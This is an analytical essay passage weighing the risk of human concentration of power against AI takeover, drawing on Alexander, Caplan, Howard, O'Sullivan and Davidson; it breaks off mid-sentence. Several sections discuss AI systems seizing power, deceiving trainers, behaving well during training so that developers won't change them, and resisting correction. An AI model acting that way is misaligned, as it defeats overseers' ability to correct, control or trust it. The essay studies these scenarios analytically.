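Alexander's calm about concentrated control depends largely on his claim that the government would restrain a company that became too powerful. Even for companies, the evidence is thin. By his own account, the government only threatened Microsoft, and it was competitors who curbed its power. He also assumes that officials would see a company's power growing and want to stop it. In 80,000 Hours' story of Apex AI, however, officials rely on advice from the company's systems and drop their objections. Officials could also end up protecting the largest companies. Fortune (2024), reporting on a dispute over open AI research between the investors Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen, noted a concern in the wider debate that people were arguing for limits in bad faith, to win rules that favour the biggest companies.

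A larger gap is that the claim doesn't cover cases where the government is the danger. If officials break up an AI company and keep its systems, or build their own, no higher authority can break up the government. Courts and elections restrain officials in some countries, but Alexander doesn't ask whether they would still do so if the officials had a superintelligence. Many other countries have no such restraints.

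This is odd, because his bomb story starts with that danger, as people in 1920 fear that America will rule the world. Yet in his list of dangers from AI, the would-be rulers are companies and private individuals, and the state is the remedy.

Near the end, Bostrom returns to states and discusses the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. He says that, apart from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it mostly failed to press its advantage. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb after four years, and Bostrom writes that even without spies it would have needed only another year or two. One short monopoly held by a democracy is weak evidence about a lasting lead, or about a lead held by a dictatorship. By February 2023, Altman was writing about a dictatorship's lead. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead" could cause grievous harm,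 and that a misaligned superintelligence could too.

Alexander's argument against publishing still holds despite this objection. If there is a hard takeoff and nobody can control the result, giving everyone the research won't protect them from a government either. But the objection weakens his dismissal of concentrated control. If no government prevents such control, the dismissal depends entirely on the claim about scale, and the lost-future argument supports that claim only if the rulers eventually fall.

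### Alexander's position in 2026

Alexander has since softened on openness without changing his ranking. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, he says he is neutral on open weights, the practice of publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, had just signed a letter in favour, and some supporters suspected AI safety advocates of leading the opposition.

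He objected to OpenAI's original plan because people didn't yet know about computing power, training and scaling. They assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could simply leak, so anyone with an open model could become their own leading laboratory. He now thinks people can use an open model but can't improve on it, so Dr. Amoral loses his shortcut. The best closed models have also stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. If companies managed to align their models, those models would have six months to warn people about a dangerous open model and help them prepare. Nobody yet knows how to align AI, so he doesn't think hobbyists with open models are spoiling something that the big companies have under control.

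Criminal use troubles him more, but he expects governments to react before it gets out of hand. Hackers would do billions of dollars of damage, and then everyone would panic and ban open weights. He finds bioterrorism scarier, but points out that the median non-state attack listed on Wikipedia killed no one, and that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempt between those two points to serve as a warning.

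He thinks an AI takeover would come without warning. A smart adversary hides its intentions until it is ready, as Japan did before Pearl Harbor, so waiting for a small disaster first would be foolish. He wants safety advocates to save their political influence for dangers like this one.

Alexander also takes corporate control more seriously than he did when he compared it to Windows. He writes that an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open, and that open weights might decide whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". But he still relies on the government to step in once a technology's harm is visible. Power that a company or a government gathers gradually may never cause a visible disaster, and by his own test that would be a reason to act against it early.

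## The objection that this comparison neglects political risk

A common objection to a ranking like Alexander's is that it neglects political risk. The objection combines three claims that are easier to judge separately. The first is that tyranny has happened many times and an AI takeover never has, so the evidence gives more reason to fear people than AI. The second is that fear of catastrophe gives leaders a reason to centralise power, so trying to prevent a catastrophe creates a danger of tyranny. The third is that whoever gets to define the threat from AI gains power by doing so.

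### Why past tyrannies ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world had been lucky. If the world was lucky, a later regime might learn from its predecessors' mistakes and last indefinitely.

He defines totalitarian regimes as governments that try to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants, and use terror on a huge scale to do it. He says the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany about 25 million and Maoist China about 65 million. But Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years, and the other two became much milder after Stalin and Mao died.

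Caplan attributes the decline of totalitarianism in the Soviet Union and China to problems of succession, not to the system's failure to work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and only military defeat removed him. In the Soviet Union, Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and let the party treat Stalin as a tyrant, which demoralised committed communists. By 1985 the party was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years and chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms snowballed. Caplan thinks the Politburo could have avoided the collapse by considering only hard-liners.

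Successors lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this from its future leaders by cutting itself off, as North Korea does. But then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk. Caplan's worst case is therefore a totalitarian world government, because there would be no other countries to make its leaders lose faith or to overthrow it.

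Technology could also help such a regime. He doesn't expect better surveillance to matter much, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept people in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to the regime was a secret sceptic rising through the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might one day expose such people, and life extension would let a dictator put off succession forever. A government run by AI systems could avoid succession too.

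Caplan then estimates the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand:

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
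| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

These figures don't fit another claim in the chapter. If a single world state carries a 25% risk and the overall risk is 5%, the chance of a single world state can be at most 20%, because 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. But Caplan also writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than 50%, his overall estimate should be above 12.5%. Perhaps he was thinking of a world government under which countries remain independent in name. In any case, he admits that he is guessing, and the gap between the last two rows of the table matters most. He thinks that uniting the world would make lasting tyranny 250 times as likely as it would be if no countries disappeared.

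This makes him suspicious of remedies for other global dangers. He imagines environmentalists giving up on separate treaties and demanding a single comprehensive one, then countries that refuse to join facing economic pressure, and eventually a global agency taking over much of what national governments now decide. On the economics site Econlib (2008), he warned that turning to world government to handle catastrophic risks could lead to a greater threat. He accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action, but he thinks few problems have turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed at the time.

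The force of the warning depends on the size of the other danger. On Caplan's figures, going from many countries to one adds almost 25 percentage points to the risk of lasting totalitarianism. If lasting totalitarianism were as bad as extinction, a world government would have to cut the risk of extinction by the same amount to be worth having. If extinction were ten times as bad, a cut of about 2.5 points would be enough. The risk from asteroids is far too small for any government to reduce it by that much. The risk from AI might be large enough, but studying totalitarian regimes such as Stalin's can't establish whether it is.

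### What the historical record can show

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) applied the argument from history to AI in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They were responding to a statement by heads of AI companies and many researchers that called for treating extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar and his co-authors argued that the greatest risks from technology have so far come from people who used it to accumulate power and wealth, and that the executives who signed the statement were in the best position to do the same with AI.

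The record of tyranny is good evidence that people will seize power when they can. The absence of an AI takeover is much weaker evidence that an AI wouldn't, because there has never been a superintelligence that could have tried. Suppose one person thinks a superintelligence would almost certainly take over and another thinks it almost certainly wouldn't. Both would expect to see no takeovers before a superintelligence exists, so the absence of takeovers so far can't settle their disagreement. History should therefore increase our fear of people without much reducing our fear of AI.

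Caplan takes the possibility of a permanent world tyranny seriously, even though no totalitarian government has ever ruled the whole world or lasted for a thousand years. He looks at what ended earlier regimes and asks what would happen without those causes. Anyone who dismisses an AI takeover for lack of precedent would have to dismiss his scenario too. His reasoning has the advantage of starting from rulers whose motives and methods historians know well. People who reason about a superintelligence have no comparable record, which should make them less certain either way.

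Lazar and colleagues' second argument depends less on precedent. They write that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever harm a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. This is plausible for seizing power, which plenty of people want. It is less plausible for extinction. Very few people want to kill everyone, and even a would-be dictator needs subjects, or at least needs to survive, but a misaligned system might cause extinction as a side effect of something else.

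They also doubted that the signatories believed their own warning, at least about existing systems or their immediate successors, and supposed that most thought runaway AI was a long way off. They argued that if the signatories did believe it, the executives should shut down their data centres at once, and the researchers should call for existing systems to be eliminated instead of trying to make them safe. David Krueger, a computer scientist who says he initiated the statement, has since reached nearly that conclusion. He now runs Evitable, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. Mattila interviewed him in April and June 2026 for *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. Krueger expected superhuman AI within about four years, thought human extinction more likely than not on the present course, and wanted to get rid of the giant AI data centres.

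### When the remedy concentrates power

In 2023 the fear that safety measures would concentrate power centred on a proposal to license AI models. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) discussed highly capable general-purpose models that might, for example, evade human control or help a non-expert make a biological weapon. They argued that such models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models can spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, reporting requirements that would let regulators see what developers are doing, and ways to enforce the standards. One option was to require a licence to deploy such a model, and possibly to develop one.

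Jeremy Howard, one of Lazar's co-authors, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that nobody can guarantee that people won't use a general-purpose model for harm, just as nobody can guarantee it for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee will have to keep the model away from the public and let people use it only through a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The company's staff will still have the full model. They can retrain it for new purposes, study how it works and use it to build the next one, so their lead will grow.

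If AI becomes extremely powerful, this difference in access becomes a difference in political power. Howard writes that if people get their information through a company's secret model, the company could shape what they believe. Anyone who wants power will then need a full model. They might steal one through bribery or blackmail, since a model is a set of numbers that anyone can copy. They could build their own for about $100 million, which he says is what GPT-4 cost to train. Or they might seek a position at one of the companies or on the licensing board, which he thinks could become the most powerful group in the world. Ordinary people who obey the law would have only the restricted service.

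If AI never becomes that powerful, Howard thinks the rules would be mostly unnecessary and might give a few companies an unfair advantage, which society could live with. He expects licensing to do the most damage if AI does become that powerful, which is the situation its supporters are worried about.

Howard's point about access is good, and the story of Apex AI depends on it, since most citizens there have only weaker versions of the systems that advise the council. But access doesn't have to be all or nothing. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when this is safe and otherwise giving them to several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors, so that no one group gets far ahead. There is also a tension in the rest of his prediction, because if thieves can copy models easily and any large company or government can afford to train one, many rival groups will have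 full models. They might form a nasty oligarchy, but it would be harder for any one of them to rule the world.

Howard would rather regulate how people use AI. He wants disclosure and safety checks when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and the most powerful models to be open source, so that experts everywhere can help defend against misuse. This is close to Altman's hope in 2015 that many good users would contain the bad ones. His proposal also relies on the claim that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That is true of a program that only returns numbers to a person, but a system that can run code and reach outside networks could do harm while its developers are still training or testing it. Holding someone liable afterwards is also no use if the harm is extinction.

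One lead author on the licensing paper has replied that its discussion of limitations acknowledges each of Howard's major points, while conceding that they should have said more about centralisation. In the paper, Anderljung and colleagues thank Howard by name for feedback and warn against both overregulation and moving too slowly. The lead author says that Howard avoided the hard case too. By this author's account, they asked Howard in a July 2023 seminar whether he would still favour releasing a system that turned out to be more like an atomic bomb than like the right to vote, and he replied that AI is not like an atomic bomb.

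Both sides' arguments have weaknesses. Acknowledging that a licensing board might abuse its power doesn't stop it from doing so, and Howard doesn't say what he would do if he were wrong about the technology. He also claims that only bombing data centres and monitoring every computer in the world could enforce the kind of safety rules in the paper, but the proposal is about a small number of projects that use enormous resources. Howard answers that volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train a large model, so rules that ignored personal computers wouldn't work. Whether he is right depends on how capable a model amateurs could build, and by 2026 Alexander thought they couldn't improve on the models that big companies release.

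Krueger's plan goes much further than licensing. Mattila, who describes himself as sceptical of both doomsday scenarios and political overreach, objects that limits on AI would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business. He also expects heavy regulation to favour the firms with the best political connections. He thinks anyone who wants to restrict basic freedoms must show that disaster is plausible, and he hasn't yet seen a convincing case.

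In the interview, Krueger distinguishes three courses. The first is to "let it rip", so that people use AI as much as they like and hand it more and more decisions because they'll lose out otherwise. The second is to "lock it down", with governments watching what everyone does on every computer. Krueger rejects this partly because it would concentrate power, and he thinks it would probably fail anyway, since past attempts at authoritarian control have all been imperfect. The third, which he favors, is to remove advanced AI altogether, along with recent chips and the factories' ability to make more. He thinks governments could do this because the industry is so concentrated, and people would keep their ordinary computers.

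This answers part of the charge. Licensing leaves powerful AI with the licence holders, while removing the chips takes it away from companies and officials as well. Governments would also have less reason to search people's laptops. But someone would still have to check that no country was running a secret data centre, and a government that cheated successfully would have the monopoly that the plan's critics fear. Caplan might see such checks as the first steps towards his global agency, but his 25% applies to a single world state, and a treaty with inspectors is a long way from that.

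### Who gains from the warning

Lazar and his co-authors compared AI executives to people who want to profit from bringing fire and also be trusted as the firefighters. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, develops this into a full argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay that Noema published in December 2025. He thinks talk of superintelligence is mainly a way to gain power. Executives warn of a terrible danger and say that someone less responsible will create it if they don't, which makes them look indispensable and public debate look like a luxury. If everyone believes superintelligence is inevitable, people stop asking whether anyone should build it.

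Meanwhile, he writes, other people suffer because present harms are neglected. Amazon warehouse workers follow routes that software calculates, and poorly paid content moderators look at images of abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter out such images. He thinks superintelligence gets much of its attention because of money. Donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation, have funded research on AI risk, and some of the movement's members have moved into government.

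O'Sullivan's best evidence comes from OpenAI, where the board tried to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company but had no formal control over the board, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. Employees threatened to leave en masse, board members resigned, and Altman came back. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set aside the language of safety when it conflicts with the interests of investors. The episode shows how weak the formal checks on one important AI company were, which is a reason to worry about concentrated control, but it has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

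A warning can be useful to the person who gives it and also be correct. It helps to ask whether people with less to gain give the same warning. Krueger, who heads a campaign group, gains attention and probably donations from public alarm, but he wants to destroy the chips that AI companies depend on, which wouldn't give him control of AI. He left the UK's AI Safety Institute partly because he couldn't continue his public campaigning there and partly because he thought its work was inadequate.

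The critics also disagree about what the executives want. O'Sullivan thinks their story justifies minimal regulation, while Lazar and his co-authors accuse them of seeking regulation that would strengthen their position. Both could be true if governments were lenient about present harms and strict with newcomers. But O'Sullivan's American example doesn't fit this very well. He complains that a US executive order reserved its strongest obligations for developers of the largest models, and those are mostly the companies he says benefit from the story.

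O'Sullivan concedes that theorists of superintelligence clarified questions about control and long-term risk, and that Elon Musk is right to advise caution. He wants citizens' assemblies with real authority over contentious uses of AI, and public or cooperative ownership of important computing resources. He also suggests that developers might have to demonstrate safety before deployment, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. These last two ideas are close to what Krueger and the supporters of licensing want, and the remaining disagreement is largely about who should decide.

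On that question the critics have a strong case, and some people in the field agree with them. *Democratising Risk*, a chapter on the study of existential risk, calls on scholars to be open about their moral and empirical assumptions, to broaden their approaches and to make the field's judgements more democratic. But a more democratic process wouldn't necessarily give the danger from AI less weight. Lazar and his co-authors ask whether a democratic majority anywhere supports creating "god-like" AI. If none does, taking political risk seriously could lead to the same halt that Krueger wants.

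### Has anyone been neglecting it?

Some of the people who worried about extinction also thought about tyranny. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2005) that Bostrom and Ćirković had asked him for his chapter, in a book whose other contributors were mostly natural scientists. A footnote in the chapter records part of his correspondence with Bostrom, who suggested that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the trouble would come later, when there was no free country left outside it.

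The footnote also mentions a 2006 paper in which Bostrom described how a country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan, an expert on tyranny, thought this highly implausible because modern communications would stop anyone from keeping such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. Bostrom, though known for his work on extinction, was therefore already taking AI-enabled tyranny seriously.

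Bostrom returned to the subject in 2017, when he distinguished the control problem from the political problem. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* draws on Caplan's chapter and directs readers to a research agenda on AI governance. The lead author who replied to Howard says that unequal power has been a central worry in AI governance since the field's first research agenda, and that their own first major publication in the field was about excessive concentration of power.

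But there has been much less practical work on the problem than writing about it. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of extreme power concentration through AI, and even fewer who did so full time. As of September 2025 it knew of one public round of grants on the subject, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. Some people in the field had also given the risk little thought. In *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, a post about an interview with the programmer Vitalik Buterin, a writer on AI risk admits to having ignored centralised power because it hadn't seemed relevant. Krueger told Mattila that many people in his own circles think almost exclusively about AI systems going rogue.

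These facts support a narrower charge than critics usually make. The few dozen people are only those who work specifically on AI and extreme concentration of power. 80,000 Hours points out that governments, courts, universities and civil society do a great deal to limit power in general, and some of that work would help here. An antitrust lawyer or an election monitor, for example, may make superintelligence harder to abuse without working on AI at all. But these institutions developed to restrain rulers who need human soldiers and workers, and they may not be able to restrain a ruler who can use AI instead.

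Some of the neglect is also deliberate. Krueger thinks a period in which a few people held all the power would probably be short, because owners who let AI make their decisions would get ahead, and control would pass to the AI. 80,000 Hours advises most people, for now, to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. It fears that clumsy efforts could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or start a scramble in which each group tries to seize it first.

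## The argument that a human takeover could be worse than an AI takeover

Alexander would have celebrated if a villain turned out to control the first superintelligence, because at least somebody would control it. Davidson suspects that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. He released his note on the question in January 2025 and updated it in May. He also regards AI takeover as a serious risk, but in the note he compares only how bad each takeover would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is.

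### Where people and AI systems get their values

People fall well short of their own moral standards, and Davidson thinks the AI models of early 2025 came closer to meeting them. He describes those models as humble, open-minded, cooperative and kind, and attributes the difference to training. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and often for cruelty too. People also keep benefiting from subtler kinds of selfishness within their own lifetimes, because society punishes only the bad behaviour it notices, and nobody can read their thoughts or watch them all day.

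A language model first learns from human writing, including all the malice in it. Its developers then reward it for answers that seem helpful, harmless and honest. During this training, they can monitor everything it does and some of its thinking, and they can reward kindness far more often than any parent could. The model could still seek power. Davidson points out that people often do, and that a superhuman system might find power very easy to get.

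The weak point is that developers reward answers that *seem* good, so a system clever enough to fool them could earn rewards for deceiving them. Davidson admits this risk will grow as AI becomes superhuman. He hopes "bootstrapping" might help, which presumably means using already trusted AI systems to supervise slightly more capable ones.

Readers who replied to the note cited experiments in which older models played simple games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time and people about 37%. But models differed a lot. In a game about donating to strangers, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate over several generations, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up never helping each other. These games are also an easy test, because a model has no use for the money. People behave less kindly than they say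 they would, and AI systems might do the same once they have something to gain.

### The people and systems that would seize power

Even if the average AI is nicer than the average person, neither is likely to take over the world, so the comparison has to be between the person and the AI that would actually do so. Davidson expects that person to be self-obsessed and to have dark triad traits, which are narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate people. An AI that seized power would have defied its developers, which suggests that its training had failed badly.

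He thinks this selection effect should, on the whole, make people more worried about AI. Human values vary, but within a familiar range, since most people like happiness, games, love and friendship. Nobody knows what a future AI will value. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) compares AI companies to employers hiring humanity's future workforce from a range of personalities far wider than has ever existed among people. If AI values could be almost anything, the worst could be very bad, and those are the ones most likely to lead to a takeover.

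In an example with invented numbers, every potential ruler has a score for how good their values are. Human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1. AI scores have a higher average of 1, because AI values are probably better, but also a larger standard deviation of 2, because nobody can be confident about them. Any potential ruler with a score below −1 would seize power if they could.

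For both groups, −1 is exactly one standard deviation below the average, so about 16% of each would seize power. On a bell curve, the members of that bottom 16% are on average 1.525 standard deviations below the middle. Their average scores are therefore:

humans: 0 − 1 × 1.525 ≈ −1.5

AI systems: 1 − 2 × 1.525 ≈ −2.1

So the average AI has better values than the average person, but because AIs' values vary more, the average AI that seizes power has worse values than the average person who does. Someone could accept everything Davidson says about how nice AI models are and still conclude that an AI takeover would be worse than a human one.

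### Disregard for rules

Davidson illustrates the selection effect with a similar graph but says that its cut-off isn't quite the right way to think about it. He argues that whether someone would seize power depends mostly on their respect for the law and for other people's freedom and property, and only partly on their long-term goals. Anyone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to take over, whether they want to cure every disease or build a palace on every planet. A ruler could therefore have quite good values but no scruples about how to pursue them.

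Developers try to teach AI both good values and corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct the system or shut it down. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that they failed to teach corrigibility, but Davidson thinks it would be only moderate evidence that they failed to teach good values. Corrigibility might be harder to teach, since some researchers think it conflicts with the natural tendencies of any capable system that pursues goals.

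The invented example can include this too. Keep the same two bell curves, but now let the 16% with the greatest disregard for rules seize power, whatever their values. What matters then is the correlation between disregard for rules and bad values. At 0 the two have no connection, and at 1 the most lawless always have the worst values. The average among those who seize power is:

average of the whole group − correlation × standard deviation × 1.525

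Suppose the correlation is 0.7 for humans, because people who would trample on everyone else's rights in order to rule the world tend to be nasty in other ways. Suppose it is only 0.3 for AI, because developers teach corrigibility and good values separately. The human average becomes 0 − 0.7 × 1 × 1.525, or about −1.1. The AI average becomes 1 − 0.3 × 2 × 1.525, or about 0.1, so the human rulers are now worse on average.

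Other assumptions give other answers:

| Who seizes power | Average human ruler | Average AI ruler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone with a score below −1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| The most lawless 16% (correlation 0.7 for humans, 0.3 for AI) | −1.1 | 0.1 |
| The most lawless 16% (correlation 0.7 for both) | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| The most lawless 16% (correlation 0.3 for humans, 0.7 for AI) | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| The most lawless 0.1% of humans and 16% of AI systems (correlation 0.7 for humans, 0.3 for AI) | −2.4 | 0.1 |
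| The most lawless 0.1% of both (correlation 0.7 for humans, 0.3 for AI) | −2.4 | −1.0 |

If the most lawless 16% of each group seize power and the human correlation is 0.7, AI rulers are better on average until their own correlation passes about 0.68. If only the most lawless 0.1% seize power, that threshold falls to about 0.5. Nobody has measured either correlation or the spread of AI values, and there are no AI rulers to measure. There is a historical record for humans, but it covers people who seized countries. Plenty of people with good values have also broken laws for a cause. The conclusion therefore depends on quantities that researchers can only guess at, and modest changes in those guesses reverse it.

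If developers got so good at teaching AI systems to respect rules that only one in a thousand would seize power, takeovers would be much rarer, but the average for AI rulers would drop from 0.1 to −1.0 (last two rows of the table). That drop would mean only that the remaining failures are more extreme, not that alignment has got worse.

Also, the correlation for AI may not be low. A capable system whose goals differ from its developers' has a reason to behave well during training so that they won't change it. Its good behaviour would then be no evidence of good values, and training in both corrigibility and kindness would have failed together. In the extreme case the correlation is 1, as in the first row of the table.

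Davidson also replies that the spread of AI values may be narrower than people fear. He doesn't expect AI to care about wholly alien things, because he thinks the world divides naturally into broad concepts that both people and AI systems pick up. Critics of the note answered that neural networks often learn goals their trainers didn't intend. One system that was supposed to identify tumours learned to identify rulers, presumably because rulers appeared in the training pictures. This is good evidence that developers may not get the goal they want, but since a ruler is an ordinary human concept, it is weak evidence that the goal they get will be incomprehensible. The critics suspect that unintended goals will become harder to recognise as systems become more complex, though one admitted that this was only an intuition.

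Values could also become strange later. Davidson notes that someone a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good, and that people abandoned this kind of morality as they learned more. An AI that learned far more than humans know might revise its values in a similar way. Human rulers might too, so he thinks critics overstate the point.

### Sadism and revenge

A single score for values doesn't show whether a ruler is indifferent to people or wants to hurt them. Davidson thinks a human is more likely than an AI to do evil things out of sadism or revenge. An AI with alien goals would have neither motive, and developers will try not to encourage them.

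This difference can reverse the result even in the first row of the table. Suppose an indifferent AI would at worst leave the universe empty, and an empty universe scores −1. Every AI that seizes power in that row would then score exactly −1, while the humans would still average −1.5, because some of them would create something worse than an empty universe. The assumption favors AI, since an indifferent system could cause a great deal of suffering as a side effect of other plans. Still, anyone who fears torment more than extinction has a reason to worry about human rulers in particular.

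Davidson also argues the other side. People with dark traits often hurt others to gain something, such as money or safety from rivals. A ruler who already has the whole world and very advanced technology has much less to gain from hurting people, and might behave better once secure. One reader of a related discussion went further, arguing that if a superintelligence does all the work, the ruler gives up almost nothing by being kind to everybody, so even a slight preference for helping over harming would be enough.

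A ruler with an obedient AI workforce might not need cruelty that serves a purpose, such as the terror that kept Stalin in power. That security would do less to prevent revenge, which people often pursue at their own expense, and nothing to prevent sadism. It would also remove a reason to be decent, because the ruler would no longer need allies, soldiers or taxpayers. One person replying to Davidson's note argued that Hitler protected his inner circle partly because he depended on it, and that without such constraints he might have killed or replaced more than 95% of humanity.

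The person who prompted that argument had claimed that almost no competent human wants everyone dead, while an AI that took over would have unpredictable goals, many of which would lead to extinction. Most of what people want beyond food and safety comes from other people, including love, admiration and fear, so a dictator who wants to be worshipped needs people to worship him. If people survive, there is also some chance that things will improve, depending on how long the regime could last. The reply was that AI companions could be funnier, braver and more attractive than humans, so a dictator might not miss the rest of us. Nobody has had the power to test this. Existing dictators haven't exterminated their subjects, but that doesn't settle the question because they still needed those subjects.

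Another argument for human rulers is that their cruelty would mostly be local. Even a horrible person rarely has strong feelings about what happens in other galaxies, so most of a universe under his rule might turn out fairly well. But people do have strong and sometimes ugly beliefs about how everyone should live. A ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows might also want the resources of those galaxies for himself.

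The comparison also depends on who would control the future if people survived. According to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, people would lose their power over the future even if a misaligned AI let them live, and the future would probably be much less good as a result. After a human takeover, one person with recognisably human preferences would make the decisions, and those preferences would determine whether the outcome was better or worse than under the AI.

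### Competence

A human ruler could also ruin the future through stupidity. Davidson thinks people are more likely than an AI to mishandle threats and binding commitments, for example by making a threat they can't take back, or to fail to control technologies that could destroy civilisation. He expects an AI able to seize the world to avoid such errors because it would have to be extremely smart, and he calls this difference "a very big deal".

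The AI's advantage in competence is probably smaller than the note suggests. The human in this comparison took over by using very capable AI, so he can get excellent advice, and even according to the note's summary, a person who followed it would do equally well. The advantage applies only if the ruler ignores his advisers, as dictators often do, or orders them to agree with him. Competence also makes a ruler better at achieving bad aims, so a sadist who listened to good advice would be more dangerous than one who kept making mistakes.

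A related advantage of human rulers is that someone in sole control can stop and think about what to do, ask AI systems to research the question for years, and then decide whom or what to trust. After an AI takeover, the future would depend on whatever values the AI happened to acquire in training. A person who had just conquered the world might reflect in this way, but the selection effect makes it less likely, since the people most willing to seize power are probably not those most willing to change their minds.

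### Training for work and training for kindness

Davidson's most serious objection to his own argument is that he may be extrapolating from an unusual period. Developers mainly trained the models he admired to be helpful, harmless and honest. Internet text is running out, so future systems may learn mostly by doing tasks in simulated environments, such as games, programming or AI research, where a program scores the result regardless of whether the system was kind.

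This training rewards the drives of a very productive employee, such as making progress every minute, using resources well, avoiding unnecessary work, and disliking it when a project runs late. These drives aren't evil, but an AI that took over the world with mainly these drives might use it for something efficient and almost worthless to people. Some training in good behaviour would continue, and Davidson still expects such an AI to create a lot of value. He isn't sure whether putting the training in good behaviour at the end would make up for how little of it there was.

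The balance would also vary by job. An AI counsellor or teacher would get plenty of training in treating people well, while one that ran a warehouse or did research might get very little. This is a problem for the argument because Carlsmith thinks scientific research is one of the abilities that bring real power, so the systems best able to take over may be among those with the least training in kindness.

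Davidson suggests that developers could train an AI programmer inside a simulated company, with colleagues and customers, instead of giving it solitary tasks with an automatic score. They could sometimes check how it behaved along the way as well as whether the program worked. He thinks this would make a takeover less likely and its results better if it happened. It would presumably cost more than automatic scoring, and competing companies might not want to pay for it.

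### Whether good behaviour lasts

All of this assumes that developers can tell good behaviour from bad. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains why that may stop being true. People can't reliably supervise a system smarter than they are, because its actions may be too complex to follow and their faults too subtle to notice. According to the essay, AI models haven't yet created this problem. The records of what they did can be so long that reviewers want another model's help, but a person can still understand them.

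The models that impressed Davidson behaved well while people could check their work. This is only weak evidence about how a superhuman system would behave, because the main reason for thinking that developers could reward only good behaviour would no longer hold. Bootstrapping would have to work at every step, and a subtle fault in one generation of models could pass to the next.

One reader of the note objected that a model like Claude is only a nice character that an AI plays because of its instructions and training, and that different instructions can produce a nasty one. Another replied that if someone plays a role in every relevant situation, it is hard to say what makes it only a role. This is reasonable for situations the model has already been in. But no model has been in a position to take over the world, so nobody has seen whether it would still play the same character then.

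Evidence suggests that developers have some influence over how a model's values carry over to new situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial documents about their model spec, which describes how the developer intends them to behave, before the usual training in good behaviour. Models trained on documents about different specs could then end up with different values, even when the later training was identical. The method also substantially reduced agentic misalignment, which is misaligned behaviour by models that act on their own instead of just answering questions.

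This helps Davidson, whose argument needs developers to be able to shape an AI's values, but it also raises two problems for him. If identical training can leave two models with different values, rewarding good behaviour doesn't by itself determine a model's values. The 2026 incidents with AI agents also suggest that a model that behaves well in conversation may not do so when it works alone for a long time.

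Even partly successful alignment might make an AI takeover less bad. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* considers cases in which a developer tries and partly fails to make a model follow its spec. The choice of spec might still matter in these cases, because the model could end up with some of the intended values. MacAskill and Davidson also think that earlier work on an AI's character might make it thoughtful after it seized power, or give it better ideas about what is valuable. They have heard from alignment researchers that training in good character has helped models behave well in new situations. This evidence is second-hand and concerns models that haven't seized power.

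### If a takeover means that alignment was hard

Several critics thought that Davidson's conclusion depends on how difficult alignment is. If alignment is easy, an AI that takes over has probably kept many of the values its developers wanted, and may well be better than a human usurper. If alignment is hard, the AI's goals could be almost anything. Davidson asked whether the difficulty of alignment changes how bad a takeover would be or only how likely it is, and one critic answered that it changes both.

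The critic has the better of this exchange, and some more invented numbers show why. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is easy or hard. If it is easy, an AI takeover has a 2% chance of happening, and if it is hard, the chance is 40%. Once a takeover has happened, the probability that alignment was hard is:

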